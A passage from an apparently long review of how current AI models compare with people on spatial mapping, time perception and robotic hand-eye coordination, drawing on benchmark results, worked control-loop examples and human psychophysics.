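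Models' scores for taking another viewpoint depend heavily on the test. In *S-Mind* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 84% on MindCube-Tiny, where a model has to combine a few photographs of the same scene. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored about 98% on one group of these questions, in which the camera turns and the photographs barely overlap. This group is labelled "rotation", but the viewer turns rather than an object, so the result does not show how either model would do on Shepard and Metzler's task.

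On ViewSpatial, a benchmark of questions from different viewpoints, GPT-6 Astra scored only 57% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56%. Five of the six general-purpose models did better on questions from a person's viewpoint than on questions from the camera's own, so something other than the change of viewpoint must be making these questions hard, perhaps having to see which way things face. Fu and colleagues give no human scores, so the size of any gap between models and people is unknown.

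GPT-6 Astra can also follow directions through simulated buildings it has never seen. In *GPT-6-Astra Lights Up Embodied Navigation*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave it instructions such as to go through the kitchen and a small living area to the bedroom on the left. It had no map, saw through one forward-facing camera, and could move 25 cm or turn 15 degrees at a time. It stopped within 3 m of the goal in 81% of attempts. No earlier method had exceeded 72%, though some were tested on a larger set of tasks.

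When the model failed, it sometimes followed a wrong landmark that fit the description, or signaled that it had arrived when it had not. These tasks resemble SPACE's route tests but depend less on an internal map, because the instructions already give the order of the rooms. Finding a shortcut it had not tried before would be better evidence that the model represents how the rooms are connected.

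Human performance is not always a high standard for such tasks. In *KilometerVision* (2026), 18 people averaged 71% on tests with videos of much larger spaces. They often failed to notice that a path had returned to an earlier place, and two of the models did better at this.

### Whether models build a map

A correct answer about a room does not show that a model has a map of it. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for more direct evidence in *Theory of Space*. They let models explore three connected rooms containing 12 objects, turning, looking and walking to things they could see. In one version the model received photographs, and in the other it received short descriptions such as "chair, front-left, near". Afterwards it had to answer questions about directions, viewpoints and positions. These are the average scores:

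| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explored with text | 72.0 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Explored with photographs | 46.0 | 57.3 | 96.4 |
| Received photographs from a program's exploration | 57.1 | 60.5 | – |

People did better with photographs and the models did much better with text, the same contrast as in SPACE. Poor exploration explains part of the models' difficulty. GPT-5.2 often went through a newly discovered door before it had finished looking around, and both models did better when a simple program chose where to look. Only three people took part, so the human scores are rough, but a gap of nearly 40 points is too large for the small sample to explain.

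At each step, Zhang and colleagues also had the model write down the coordinates of every object it had seen and the direction each one faced. GPT-5.2's final map had about 91% of the directions right with text but only 20% with photographs, although there were just four directions to choose from. Positions were more accurate than directions, but they got worse over time as the models replaced correct entries with wrong ones. When the researchers moved or turned some objects after the exploration, the models often kept to the old layout even after seeing the new one.

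A model does not necessarily base its answers on the map it writes. But when Zhang and colleagues gave the models a correct map, the models got about 95% of the answers right, so they could use a map much better than they could make one. Weaker models may be unable to use even a correct map. In *MindCube* (2025), giving one to a small model lowered its score from 38% to 32%.

Block counting gives another reason to doubt that models' right answers come from a full picture of a scene. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could count the boxes in a stack, including hidden ones that must be there to hold up the rest, and also asked for the number of columns, layers and visible boxes. The best models often gave the right total for a stack but wrong answers about its parts, while people's answers were usually consistent. The researchers asked each question separately,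 so the results don't reveal how a model reached its total, but they do show that it lacked a consistent description of the stack to use for every question.

Fu and colleagues examined the internal activity of smaller models that allow such inspection. They trained a small network to predict from this activity the three-dimensional position of each part of a scene, relative to the first photograph's viewpoint. For Qwen3.5-4B, the network recovered 61% of the points in the first photograph but only 11% of those in the others. The model apparently represented each photograph fairly well without combining them into a single scene.

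If the small network can't find a map in a model, that doesn't prove the model has none, because the map could be in a form the network can't decode. In this case, the model's behaviour was also consistent with its having no map. Even after training on spatial questions, two versions of the model correctly identified how the camera had moved between two photographs only 53% and 57% of the time. All their errors put the second camera on the mirror-image side.

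### What training on spatial data changes

Training on spatial questions raises scores. *SpatialSpeak* (2026) reports 73% on VSI-Bench for a model with only four billion parameters, well above Gemini 3.8 Flash. But when *ReVSI* tested six specially trained models, all of them gained less on the corrected questions than on the originals. One had improved from 33% to 65% on VSI-Bench but only from 33% to 46% on ReVSI, and another scored lower on ReVSI after training than before.

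Training can even teach a model to ignore its visual input. The researchers removed every frame that showed the object a model had to count, so the right answer was zero. People were right every time, GPT-5.2 was right 74% of the time, and Gemini 3 Pro 62%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 56% of the time, but two models produced by further training it were right only 1% and 8% of the time. They had presumably learned from their training questions that the answer is never zero.

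The effect depends on what the training rewards. Fu and colleagues compared ordinary training on worked answers with their own method, S-Mind. S-Mind also trains the model to place everything it sees in one three-dimensional scene and to rotate that scene whenever its reasoning moves to a new viewpoint.

| Qwen3.5-4B | Correct on MindCube-Tiny | Points recovered from the other photographs |
|---|---|---|
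| Before training | 46% | 11% |
| Trained on worked answers | 73% | 14% |
| Trained with S-Mind | 82% | 65% |

Ordinary training greatly improved the answers but barely improved the internal map. With S-Mind, both improved, and the model seems to use the map. When Fu and colleagues replaced the turned scene with the original one, 9% of the answers changed, while a random disturbance of the same size changed 1.6%. For questions asked from a viewpoint that no photograph showed, 21% changed. After further training, the model's score also rose from 42% to 54% on ViewSpatial, which was not a source of its training data. That is close to GPT-6 Astra's 57%, though the model is small enough to run on a single graphics card.

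Researchers have also tried letting models reason or answer in pictures, since a drawing can show a layout that is awkward to put into words. So far this has not helped much. In *MindCube*, adding intermediate views between the photographs raised a small model's score by 0.09 points. *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) compares models that answer spatial questions in text with models that answer by generating an image. GPT-5.4 scored 61% with text and GPT Image 2 scored 54% with images, while people scored 88%. Because these are different models, the comparison does not isolate the effect of drawing. People outscored the best model by the most, 51 points, on questions about perspective.

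## Perceiving and reasoning about time

Some tests of spatial perception also involve time, such as the VSI-Bench questions about the order in which objects appear. Ordering events is only part of how people perceive and reason about time, and a system can have some of the four abilities below without the others.

| Ability | Example | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about dates, order and duration in text | A loaf goes into the oven at 11:35 and needs 40 minutes. When is it done? | The facts in the text and some arithmetic |
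| Perceiving order and duration in video or sound | Is this film of rising dough running forwards or backwards? | The pictures or sounds in sequence |
| Sensing how much time has passed | How long has the loaf been in the oven? | A clock, inside the system or outside it |
| Remembering to act later | Take the loaf out at 12:15, and do the washing-up until then. | A stored intention and something to trigger it |

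### How people judge intervals

When people try to press a button after exactly 10 seconds, without counting, they are sometimes early and sometimes late. With longer intervals their attempts spread out more. Psychologists call this the scalar property of timing, because the spread grows in proportion to the interval:

standard deviation of the estimates = k × interval

The constant k varies with the person and the task. If k is 0.15 for one person, the standard deviation is 1.5 seconds for a 10-second interval and 9 seconds for a 60-second interval. About two thirds of this person's attempts would then fall between 8.5 and 11.5 seconds for the shorter interval and between 51 and 69 seconds for the longer one.

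Scalar timing theory proposes that the brain times intervals by adding up pulses from an internal pacemaker. Independent errors in the pulses would not produce the scalar property, because they would partly cancel out. The spread at 60 seconds would then be only √6 times the spread at 10, or 3.7 seconds instead of 9. The scalar property requires an error that stretches or shrinks the whole timed interval, such as a pacemaker that runs a little fast on one attempt and a little slow on the next.

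People can badly misjudge how much time has passed over weeks. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs*, recounts how the geologist Michel Siffre spent two months of 1962 in a cave without a clock, a calendar or daylight. He came out on 14 September believing it was 20 August, 25 days earlier, although he had kept to a sleep cycle of about 24 and a half hours. A machine that made the same error would be no worse than Siffre, but it would be worse than almost anyone if it could not tell 10 seconds from 60.

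### What a language model receives

A language model receives text as a sequence of numerical codes, called tokens, and adds more of them one at a time. The sequence records order but not duration. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), a model can learn from its training data how long tasks take people, and it can read the current time if the software running the model puts a timestamp in the prompt. But it has no access to its own speed or to the time since it began its answer. In the paper's example, 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre chip, 8 seconds through an online service and 20 seconds on a home computer, and the model can't tell from the prompt which of these applies.

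A model could roughly estimate elapsed time by counting tokens if it knew how fast it generated them. In one test from *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tell the model to assume a constant speed and ask which of two responses took longer to generate. The response with more tokens must have taken longer, so the model can work out the answer without sensing time.

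A model also computes nothing between calls. If an agent starts a program that runs for an hour, the output directly follows the command in the sequence, just as it would if the program had taken a second. Without timestamps, an agent that works for hours can't tell that a deadline is close or that a share price it looked up is out of date. A model can't start itself at a set time either, so the harness has to call it.

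### Dates and clock faces

Text-based tests of reasoning about time avoid these problems because the text contains everything the model needs. *ChronoState* (2026) describes two of them, TRAM and Test of Time, which cover the order, duration and frequency of events, as well as arithmetic with times. A model could answer every question correctly without being able to tell whether a minute or a month had passed since the previous one.

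Reading a clock face requires vision as well as reasoning about time. In ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, a model first has to decide whether an analogue clock shows a possible time and, if so, read it. For example, a clock with its minute hand on the 8 and its hour hand exactly on the 3 shows an impossible time, because at 3:40 the hour hand should be two thirds of the way from the 3 to the 4. The model then has to add or subtract some time, turn one of the hands by a given angle, and convert the time from New York's time zone to others.

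When Alek Safar launched the benchmark in September 2025, five people read 89.1% of the 180 clocks correctly, and the best of 11 models read 13.3%. The median error was three minutes for people and an hour for that model. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index as showing that GPT-5.4 High had reached 50.6% by April 2026. Illingworth reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max led in September with 66.7%, compared with 90.7% for people.

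Illingworth thinks the gap narrowed because developers can generate as many labelled clock faces as they like. If so, the gain may not carry over to other abilities that involve time. The test mostly measures spatial perception, since the hard part is judging the angles of the hands. A model that receives the time as text doesn't need this skill.

### Order in video and sound

Many video benchmarks are meant to test whether models perceive time, but models can often answer the questions without doing so. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that leading video models still did notably well on earlier benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. The models could presumably guess the usual course of events from a few individual frames.

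*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (Rahman, 2026) measured how much of a score depends on the order of the video frames. On one benchmark, TempCompass, shuffling the frames lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL by 15 percentage points overall. The loss was 37 points on questions about how something changed, but only one point on questions about speed or about what action was taking place. The models tested answered about half of the action questions correctly from blank frames, compared with the 29% expected from guessing.

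Even when a question depends on the order of events, a model may not get that order from the pictures. Each video frame has a position code marking its place in the sequence. Rahman reversed the frames of a video but left the codes in their original order. In one reversed clip, the background changed from blue to pink, but the codes implied pink to blue. Qwen3-VL's answer, "blue to pink", matched the pictures, while Molmo2, which has a similar score on the benchmark, gave the order implied by the codes. Molmo2 described backwards videos correctly when the codes matched the pictures, so it could process the reversed pictures. Rahman tested only small open models, and larger ones may behave differently.

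A film played backwards is a more direct test, because the same pictures appear in both versions. Matta, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Which Way Does Time Flow?*, used three-second clips that ten people had already judged in an earlier experiment. In one, a large lump of snow rises back onto a roof. They kept 212 clips and showed each one forwards and backwards:

| | Correct direction |
|---|---|
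| People | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, brief reasoning | 61.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.1% |
| GPT-5 | 56.1% |
| Guessing | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored only 60.6% even when it received all 30 frames per second, so missing frames do not explain the gap. Longer reasoning did not help either, and it lowered Gemini's score to 58.7%. Most models answered "forwards" too often, and GPT-4o did so for 87% of the clips.

People share this bias. On the full set of clips, they misjudged 39% of the reversed ones and 9% of the others. Matta and colleagues kept only clips on which people had largely agreed, and left out repetitive movements that look natural in both directions. This selection makes the test a fairer measure of whether models see the obvious, but it also raises the human score, which was 77.6% beforehand. The task also requires some knowledge of physics, since a model could perceive the snow rising and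 not notice that this is impossible.

Later studies also find weaknesses. In *Moment-Video* (2026), a test of very brief events, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% on clips of five to ten seconds and 29% on clips of 20 to 60 seconds. *IsoVRBench* (2026) checked whether nine models that developers use to grade generated videos gave a video a lower score when its frames were out of order. The models' rankings on five published benchmarks did not predict their results, and the model best at noticing shuffled frames came last on one of those benchmarks.

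Researchers can vary the duration of sounds precisely. In *Psychophysics of Duration Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Abbood, Fu and Collier (2026) sped up and slowed down eight well-known tunes, including "Happy Birthday". In a 1991 experiment, people typically recognised such tunes when each note lasted between 0.16 and 1.28 seconds. When the notes were longer, people could hear each one clearly but no longer heard a melody.

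None of the 21 models could reliably name the tunes at normal speed, so Abbood and colleagues first played them labelled examples of all eight. Seven models then did well enough to continue, and most of these did best at speeds within the human range. The best speed shifted when the researchers changed the speed of the examples. Apparently the models were matching the new recording to the examples, which worked best when the two had similar speeds, rather than showing a human-like limit.

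Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, still recognising around 80% of the tunes when the notes were too long for most people to recognise them. It may have written down the notes internally and compared them, as trained musicians can. It could name a tune well this way without needing to hear the notes as a melody.

### Estimating elapsed time

Garikaparthi asked four models to estimate how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing code or summarising a text, and then timed them.

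| | Median ratio of estimate to actual time | Correlation between estimates and actual times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.1 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The two smaller models' estimates were closer to the actual times on average but did not reliably correlate with them. GPT-5's estimates were far too long but tended to rise with the actual times, perhaps because it could distinguish bigger tasks from smaller ones.

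Garikaparthi also asked GPT-5 which of two tasks would take it longer. It was right about only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task labelled harder was the quicker one. This is worse than chance, but Garikaparthi chose these pairs so that picking the harder task would give the wrong answer, and in one pair the times were as close as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds. Models were nearly always right about randomly chosen pairs.

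These are predictions, which a system could make well or badly without any sense of time. Estimates made afterwards are a better test. GPT-4o estimated that tasks lasting 8 seconds had taken 42 seconds, and that tasks lasting 10 minutes had taken 30 seconds. Garikaparthi did not test people, but under the scalar formula, someone with a k of 0.15 would have a standard deviation of 90 seconds at 10 minutes, so an estimate of 30 seconds would be more than six standard deviations too short. People are less accurate when they don't know in advance that they will have to estimate the time, but an error of that size would still be extraordinary.

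More recent agents also predict their running times badly. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. On one set of tasks, Claude Code with the Fable model overestimated its time by a factor of three, and Codex with the Sol model by a factor of seven. The errors were largest on short tasks and disappeared only on tasks of several hours. On another set, the agents tended to predict about an hour and a half. A guess that varies little will be right whenever a task takes about that long, so the accuracy on long tasks is weak evidence that the agents can judge time.

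Researchers usually measure the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to finish it, so an agent with little sense of time can still complete tasks that are many hours long. It might do eight hours of human work in 20 minutes, and could do it equally well if it believed a week had passed. The length of task an agent can finish is therefore evidence of its skill and persistence, but not of its sense of time.

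### Using the time once it is known

Timestamps solve only part of the problem, because a model also has to act on them. For *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) wrote conversations in which an agent looks something up and the user later asks about it again. The agent can repeat its earlier answer or check again. After an hour, it should look up a share price again, but not the radius of the Earth.

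The researchers varied the length of time before the last question, asked at least five people per case what the agent should do, and kept the 3,016 cases on which people clearly agreed. They then averaged two percentages: how often the model checked when people wanted it to, and how often it refrained when they did not. A model that always checks gets 100% and 0%, so it scores 50%. Models scored about 50% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. Further training on such cases helped, which suggests that the models had lacked practice at using timestamps.

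Models seem to cope better with limits they can count. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of agents negotiated under a deadline. They nearly always reached a deal when the limit was a number of turns. When the limit was in real time, their results often improved substantially if the harness kept showing them the time left.

Psychologists call remembering to act later "prospective memory". *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) divides it into forming an intention, retaining it, starting to act at the right moment, and carrying the action out. Retaining the intention is easy for current models. In *TriggerBench* (2026), leading models recalled about 98% of earlier information when asked for it, even in texts of 100,000 tokens, but did clearly worse when they had to bring it up unprompted at the right moment. Some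 strong reasoning models tended to give reminders all the time, which avoids missing the right moment but would soon annoy a user.

*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts Virtual Week, a test designed for people. An agent goes through seven simulated days, keeping up an ongoing activity while deciding whether any postponed task is due. GPT-5.4 did best of the eight models tested, with an F1 score of 65.1%. F1 penalises both missed tasks and false alarms. *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* (2026) reports a higher score from small models whose harness keeps a structured list of intentions. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be record-keeping, which ordinary software can do.

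### Whether reading a clock counts

One could argue that an agent doesn't need a sense of time if it can read a clock and keep a list. People also rely on clocks and diaries, and using a timer doesn't make someone a worse cook. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing an AI system together with its built-in tools, provided that people get the same tools. On that view, an agent that takes the loaf out at 12:15 passes, regardless of how it knew the time.

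But they also point out that a system that searches the internet for historical facts is no longer showing what it remembers. Similarly, an agent that subtracts one timestamp from another shows that it can do arithmetic. Using a clock should count if the claim is that the agent can keep appointments, but not if the claim is that it perceives time as people do, because people can tell 10 seconds from a minute without a clock.

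The human sense of time also prompts people to look at the clock, so a clock doesn't fully replace it. A cook who has forgotten to set a timer may still feel that the bread has been in the oven too long. An agent without this sense has to check the time at fixed intervals or rely on the harness to interrupt it. *ChronoState* instead tests feeding the elapsed time into the model as a number outside the visible prompt. The model would then have a continuous signal of passing time without having to check, which is closer to what an internal pacemaker gives a person.

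## Hand-eye coordination in robots and on screens

Hand-eye coordination means using sight to guide a movement while it is under way. A system has to locate its hand and its target, then correct the movement before that information goes out of date. Robots can now fold shirts and tidy kitchens they have never seen before, but researchers have rarely compared them directly with people. AI agents also click on things on screens, but this usually requires no hand-eye coordination.

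### The control loop and its delays

Suppose a robot is reaching for a cup. It takes a camera image, estimates where the cup and its hand are, and sends a command to its motors. Once the hand has moved a little, the robot takes a new image, estimates the remaining distance, and sends a corrected command. It repeats this loop until the hand reaches the cup.

The simplest way to choose the command is called visual servoing. The commanded velocity is proportional to the error that the camera shows:

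velocity = λ × (position of the cup − position of the hand)

The constant λ (lambda) is called the gain. If the hand is 10 cm from the cup and the gain is 5 per second, the robot moves its hand at 50 cm per second. As the hand gets closer, the error shrinks and the hand slows down.

A camera measures errors in pixels, not centimetres, so the full version of the law includes a conversion:

v = −λ L⁺ e

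Here e is the difference between where features such as the cup's edges appear in the image and where they should appear. The matrix L describes how the robot's movements shift those features, and its pseudoinverse L⁺ turns a desired shift in the image into a movement.

L depends on how far away the cup is, but the robot doesn't need to know this distance exactly. If a wrong estimate makes every correction 20% too large, the next image shows the remaining error and the robot can correct that too. A robot can therefore be well coordinated even if it would do badly on a test of judging distances.

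Delay can do more harm. Suppose the robot takes an image every 0.1 seconds and keeps its velocity constant in between. With a gain of 5, it covers half the distance shown in the image during each interval. If it needs 0.2 seconds to process an image, it will still be moving at full speed when it reaches the cup, because it is responding to an image from 0.2 seconds earlier. The table shows the distance left in centimetres, with negative numbers once the hand has passed the cup.

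| Seconds | No delay, gain 5 | 0.2 s delay, gain 5 | 0.2 s delay, gain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.3 | −5.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −7.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | −5.0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | −1.3 | −0.1 |

With the delay and a gain of 5, the hand overshoots by 7.5 cm and would probably knock the cup over. Reducing the gain to 2 cuts the overshoot to less than half a centimetre, but the hand takes longer to arrive. With a gain above about 6.2, each swing would be bigger than the last.

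People have the same problem, because what they see takes at least a tenth of a second to affect a reach. The brain compensates partly by predicting where the hand will be, so it doesn't have to wait for the eyes to confirm it. A robot can do this too if it can predict the effects of its own commands.

### Models that turn images into movements

A programmer who builds this loop by hand must specify which features to track and how to grasp each kind of object. That is feasible for identical parts on an assembly line, but not for a pile of laundry. A vision-language-action model replaces these specifications with a neural network that turns images and a written instruction into movements.

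*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The model receives images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, as well as a few earlier frames and the positions of the robot's joints. The prompt gives the task, such as "peel vegetables", and can add the current step and the desired speed and quality. A second model can supply pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later.

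The network outputs motor commands in groups of 50, called action chunks. Most of the robots carry out 50 commands per second, so a chunk usually covers one second of movement. The robot follows the first 15 or 25 commands and then switches to a new chunk based on newer images.

Chunks are useful because the model takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute its output, while the robot needs a new command every 20 milliseconds. Ai and colleagues also simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, so that the model would learn to continue smoothly from movements the robot had already begun. Running the model on the robot instead of on a distant computer, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes, can also reduce delay.

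Even so, the loop is slower than a person's. If someone moves the cup just after π0.7 has taken its images, the robot will follow the old plan for another 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and the model then needs time to compute a new one. In the worst case, the robot would take about 0.34 to 0.63 seconds to respond, while people start to correct a reach within about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. The difference hardly matters if the cup stays still, but it would matter if the robot had to catch a falling one.

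π0.7 learned mainly from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. Ai and colleagues added videos of people doing tasks themselves, images and text from the web, and recordings of earlier models, including their failures. To stop the new model from copying the failures, they labelled recordings with the speed, the quality from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When they use the model, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a fast time.

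In an experiment on folding laundry, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the human recordings, or on all of them. Models with the labels kept improving as the worse recordings were added, while models without the labels could get worse.

### What the strongest robots can do

Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) reported in *π0.5* that an earlier Physical Intelligence model could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes outside its training data, on tasks lasting 10 to 15 minutes. π0.7 can also make espresso, fold boxes and peel vegetables. It matched models the company had trained separately for particular tasks, and it folded varied laundry and built boxes faster than they did.

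Ai and colleagues tested how well π0.7 followed instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that it had not seen in training. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, and the model followed far more of them than its predecessors did. Across all the experiments, it often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or on familiar tasks with a new kind of robot.

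It is hard to establish that a task is unfamiliar, though. Ai and colleagues point out that their training data is so large and varied that it may contain related skills even when nobody deliberately recorded the task. This is the physical equivalent of contamination. None of the company's own robot recordings showed the air-fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in other researchers' data.

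The air fryer also shows the difference between carrying out a movement and planning a task. π0.7 could not cook a sweet potato when simply asked to, but its hand-eye coordination was good enough to load the fryer when a person told it each step, such as "open the air fryer". Ai and colleagues then trained a planning model on these spoken instructions, and the robot did about as well with that model in place of the person.

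In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that Gemini Robotics 2 extended this kind of control to the whole body of a humanoid robot, "from feet to fingertips", and could also control other robots with two arms. *Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026) reported that dexterity still lagged. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a successor, describing it as the company's most capable model of this kind, with better dexterity and reliability. *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (InfoQ, 2026) added that it should also learn faster. These are improvements on the company's earlier models, so we can't tell from them how the new one compares with a person.

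Robots in workplaces still need some human help. Physical Intelligence quotes a partner company whose order-packing robots became faster and more successful with π0.6, the model before π0.7. The partner says this meant "less fatigue for our remote intervention team", so people still stepped in when the robots got stuck.

### Independent tests

For *RoboArena*, Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked evaluators at seven universities to choose the tasks, the objects and the number of attempts, which a company chooses itself when it tests its own robot. Each evaluator arranged objects in front of a robot arm, wrote an instruction and ran two models one after the other without knowing which was which. The evaluator then scored each model's progress from 0 to 100 and said which did better.

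The evaluators made 612 such comparisons. They also ran the other five models on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total. Atreya and colleagues used the full set of progress scores to make a reference ranking. The blind comparisons came closer to that ranking than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per model. A ranking based on a few of a developer's own tasks may therefore be misleading, even if the developer is honest.

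The models were fairly reliable at picking up, putting down and pushing objects, but had more trouble with tools, cloth and tasks that required precise alignment. Atreya and colleagues used an OpenAI model to summarise the evaluators' comments on the strongest system, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0-FAST. According to the summary, the system sometimes missed an object, detected the miss and tried again, which is an example of hand-eye coordination. At other times it froze after one failed attempt or held an object over the right place without letting go.

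However, most of these tasks are a weak test of whether a robot can correct a movement while making it, because the objects stay still. A robot could succeed at some of them by looking once, planning a path and then ignoring its cameras. Moving the cup during the reach would be a simple test of whether the robot was still using them. The models ran on remote servers, and Atreya and colleagues found the extra delay negligible for such tasks, but they acknowledge that faster tasks may require models to run locally.

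RoboArena is still a public leaderboard, and teams have tried to game it. Pertsch (2026), in *Benchmark manipulation allegations on RoboArena*, said in June that the maintainers had found evidence of manipulation and changed their procedures. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams volunteered as evaluators but often left their assigned evaluations unfinished. Teams were expected to host their own models, so an evaluator might recognize when their own model was running, and the evaluation would then no longer be blind.

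The same article compares RoboArena with two simulated benchmarks and finds that no model leads on all three. On one of the simulated benchmarks, RoboLab, NVIDIA ranks π0-FAST only 18th. It succeeded in 98 of 420 attempts on one group of tasks and 14 of 220 on another. Newer models have overtaken it, but these leaderboards only rank models against one another and don't measure how far the best one is from human performance.

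### Direct comparisons with people

Ai and colleagues made the clearest direct comparison. They had π0.7 fold T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, although all its training in folding laundry had come from other robots, mostly smaller and lighter. They also asked ten people to operate the same arms by remote control. The operators had an average of 375 hours' experience with various robots, but none had folded a shirt with these arms. Each made three attempts without practice.

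| | Average progress | Complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

The results are close, but the sample is small. With about 80% success in 30 attempts, the operators' true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 90%. The published 80.6% is slightly odd, since 24 successes out of 30 would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. Neither measure takes speed into account, as long as the shirt is folded within the time limit.

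More importantly, the operators had to use two-fingered grippers on robot arms that Ai and colleagues describe as hard to control precisely. An adult folding a shirt by hand at home has ten fingers, a sense of touch and years of practice, and would almost never fail. The operators would probably also have improved quickly with practice. The experiment shows that π0.7 can control an unfamiliar robot about as well as an experienced operator can at first, which is impressive but far below human dexterity.

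It does show that the model could adapt to different hardware and had not simply memorised a sequence of arm movements. With the smaller robots, operators often tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table. With the industrial arms, π0.7 gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited those arms better.

### Pointing and playing on a screen

Pointing at things on a screen also involves hand-eye coordination, at least for people. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Fitts found that the time a person takes to reach a target depends on its distance D and its width W:

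time = a + b × log₂(2D / W)

The constants a and b depend on the person and the device. Suppose a is 0.1 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds. A button 2 cm wide and 16 cm away gives log₂(16) = 4, so reaching it takes 0.1 + 4 × 0.15 = 0.7 seconds. Halving the width or doubling the distance raises the logarithm to 5 and the time to 0.85 seconds.

One explanation for Fitts's law is that people make repeated corrections. The robot with no delay and a gain of 5 behaves similarly. It halves the remaining distance to the target every 0.1 seconds, so it needs log₂(2D / W) steps to get within half the target's width of its centre. Real reaches are less regular, but smaller targets do require more correction.

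An AI agent that uses a computer usually doesn't have to correct a movement while making it. It receives a screenshot and outputs the coordinates of a button, and software places the pointer there, taking no longer to reach a distant button than a near one. If the agent misses, it has misjudged where the button is, which is a failure of spatial perception. An agent that books a flight shows that it can read the screen, find the right buttons and plan, but not that it can guide a movement by sight.

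The entry in Hendrycks and colleagues' list closest to hand-eye coordination is "pointer fluency", the speed and accuracy of moving a pointer. It needs to be tested carefully, because an agent that outputs coordinates could get full marks without any coordination. A better test would let the agent control only the pointer's velocity, make the target drift, and keep the screen running while the agent decides what to do. Fitts's law would then give the human standard for each target size. To pass, an agent would have to be as fast and accurate as a person, but it would not have to obey the law.

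Fast games come closer to such a test. In 2015 a Google DeepMind system that learned from screen images outscored a professional games tester at Pong and Breakout, in which the player has to watch a ball and move a paddle to meet it. But the simulator waited while the system chose each move, so processing delays could not make it overshoot. Games run this way test whether a player can choose the right correction, but not whether it can do so in time.

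### Whether coordination belongs to intelligence

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills because they consider them a matter of actuators rather than the mind, and the example of paralysis seems to support this view. Someone who loses the use of their arms and legs after a spinal injury is as intelligent as before, so an intelligence test should not mark them down for being unable to lift a cup.

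But such an injury damages the connection to the muscles, not the parts of the brain that guide movement. Some people with paralysis have steered cursors and robotic arms by sight, using electrodes implanted in their brains. R.V. had the opposite problem. Her hands worked, but she could not guide them properly because of brain damage. These cases show that control of a movement is separate from the body that makes it, so the argument about actuators justifies leaving out strength and reach, but not control.

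R.V. may have been no less intelligent for gripping things badly, but if Hendrycks and colleagues leave out coordination for that reason, they should leave out vision and hearing too. Blind people are no less intelligent than sighted people, yet visual processing makes up a tenth of the score. A more consistent reason for leaving out coordination would be that the definition covers only work that a person could do at a desk.

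Burnell and colleagues do include motor control, and they treat it as skill in carrying out actions, at least partly separate from deciding what to do. The air-fryer experiment supports this, since π0.7 could carry out steps it could not plan. But the separation is only partial, because when π0.7 changed its grip for the industrial arms, choosing the movement and carrying it out were hard to tell apart.

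Their approach also fits people with paralysis reasonably well, provided the score is read as a description of what someone can do. Someone who can't move their arms can't do some things that most people can, but that implies nothing about how well they think. The score is misleading only if someone treats the lowest result in the profile as a measure of overall intelligence.

Researchers in embodied cognition, who hold that thinking depends on having a body and acting with it, treat movement as much more central to intelligence. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (2026) calls physical intelligence "a central test" of general intelligence, because acting well often requires a system to anticipate how its actions will change the world. Da Pelo and colleagues go furthest in practice, giving sensorimotor ability half the weight in their measure of generality.

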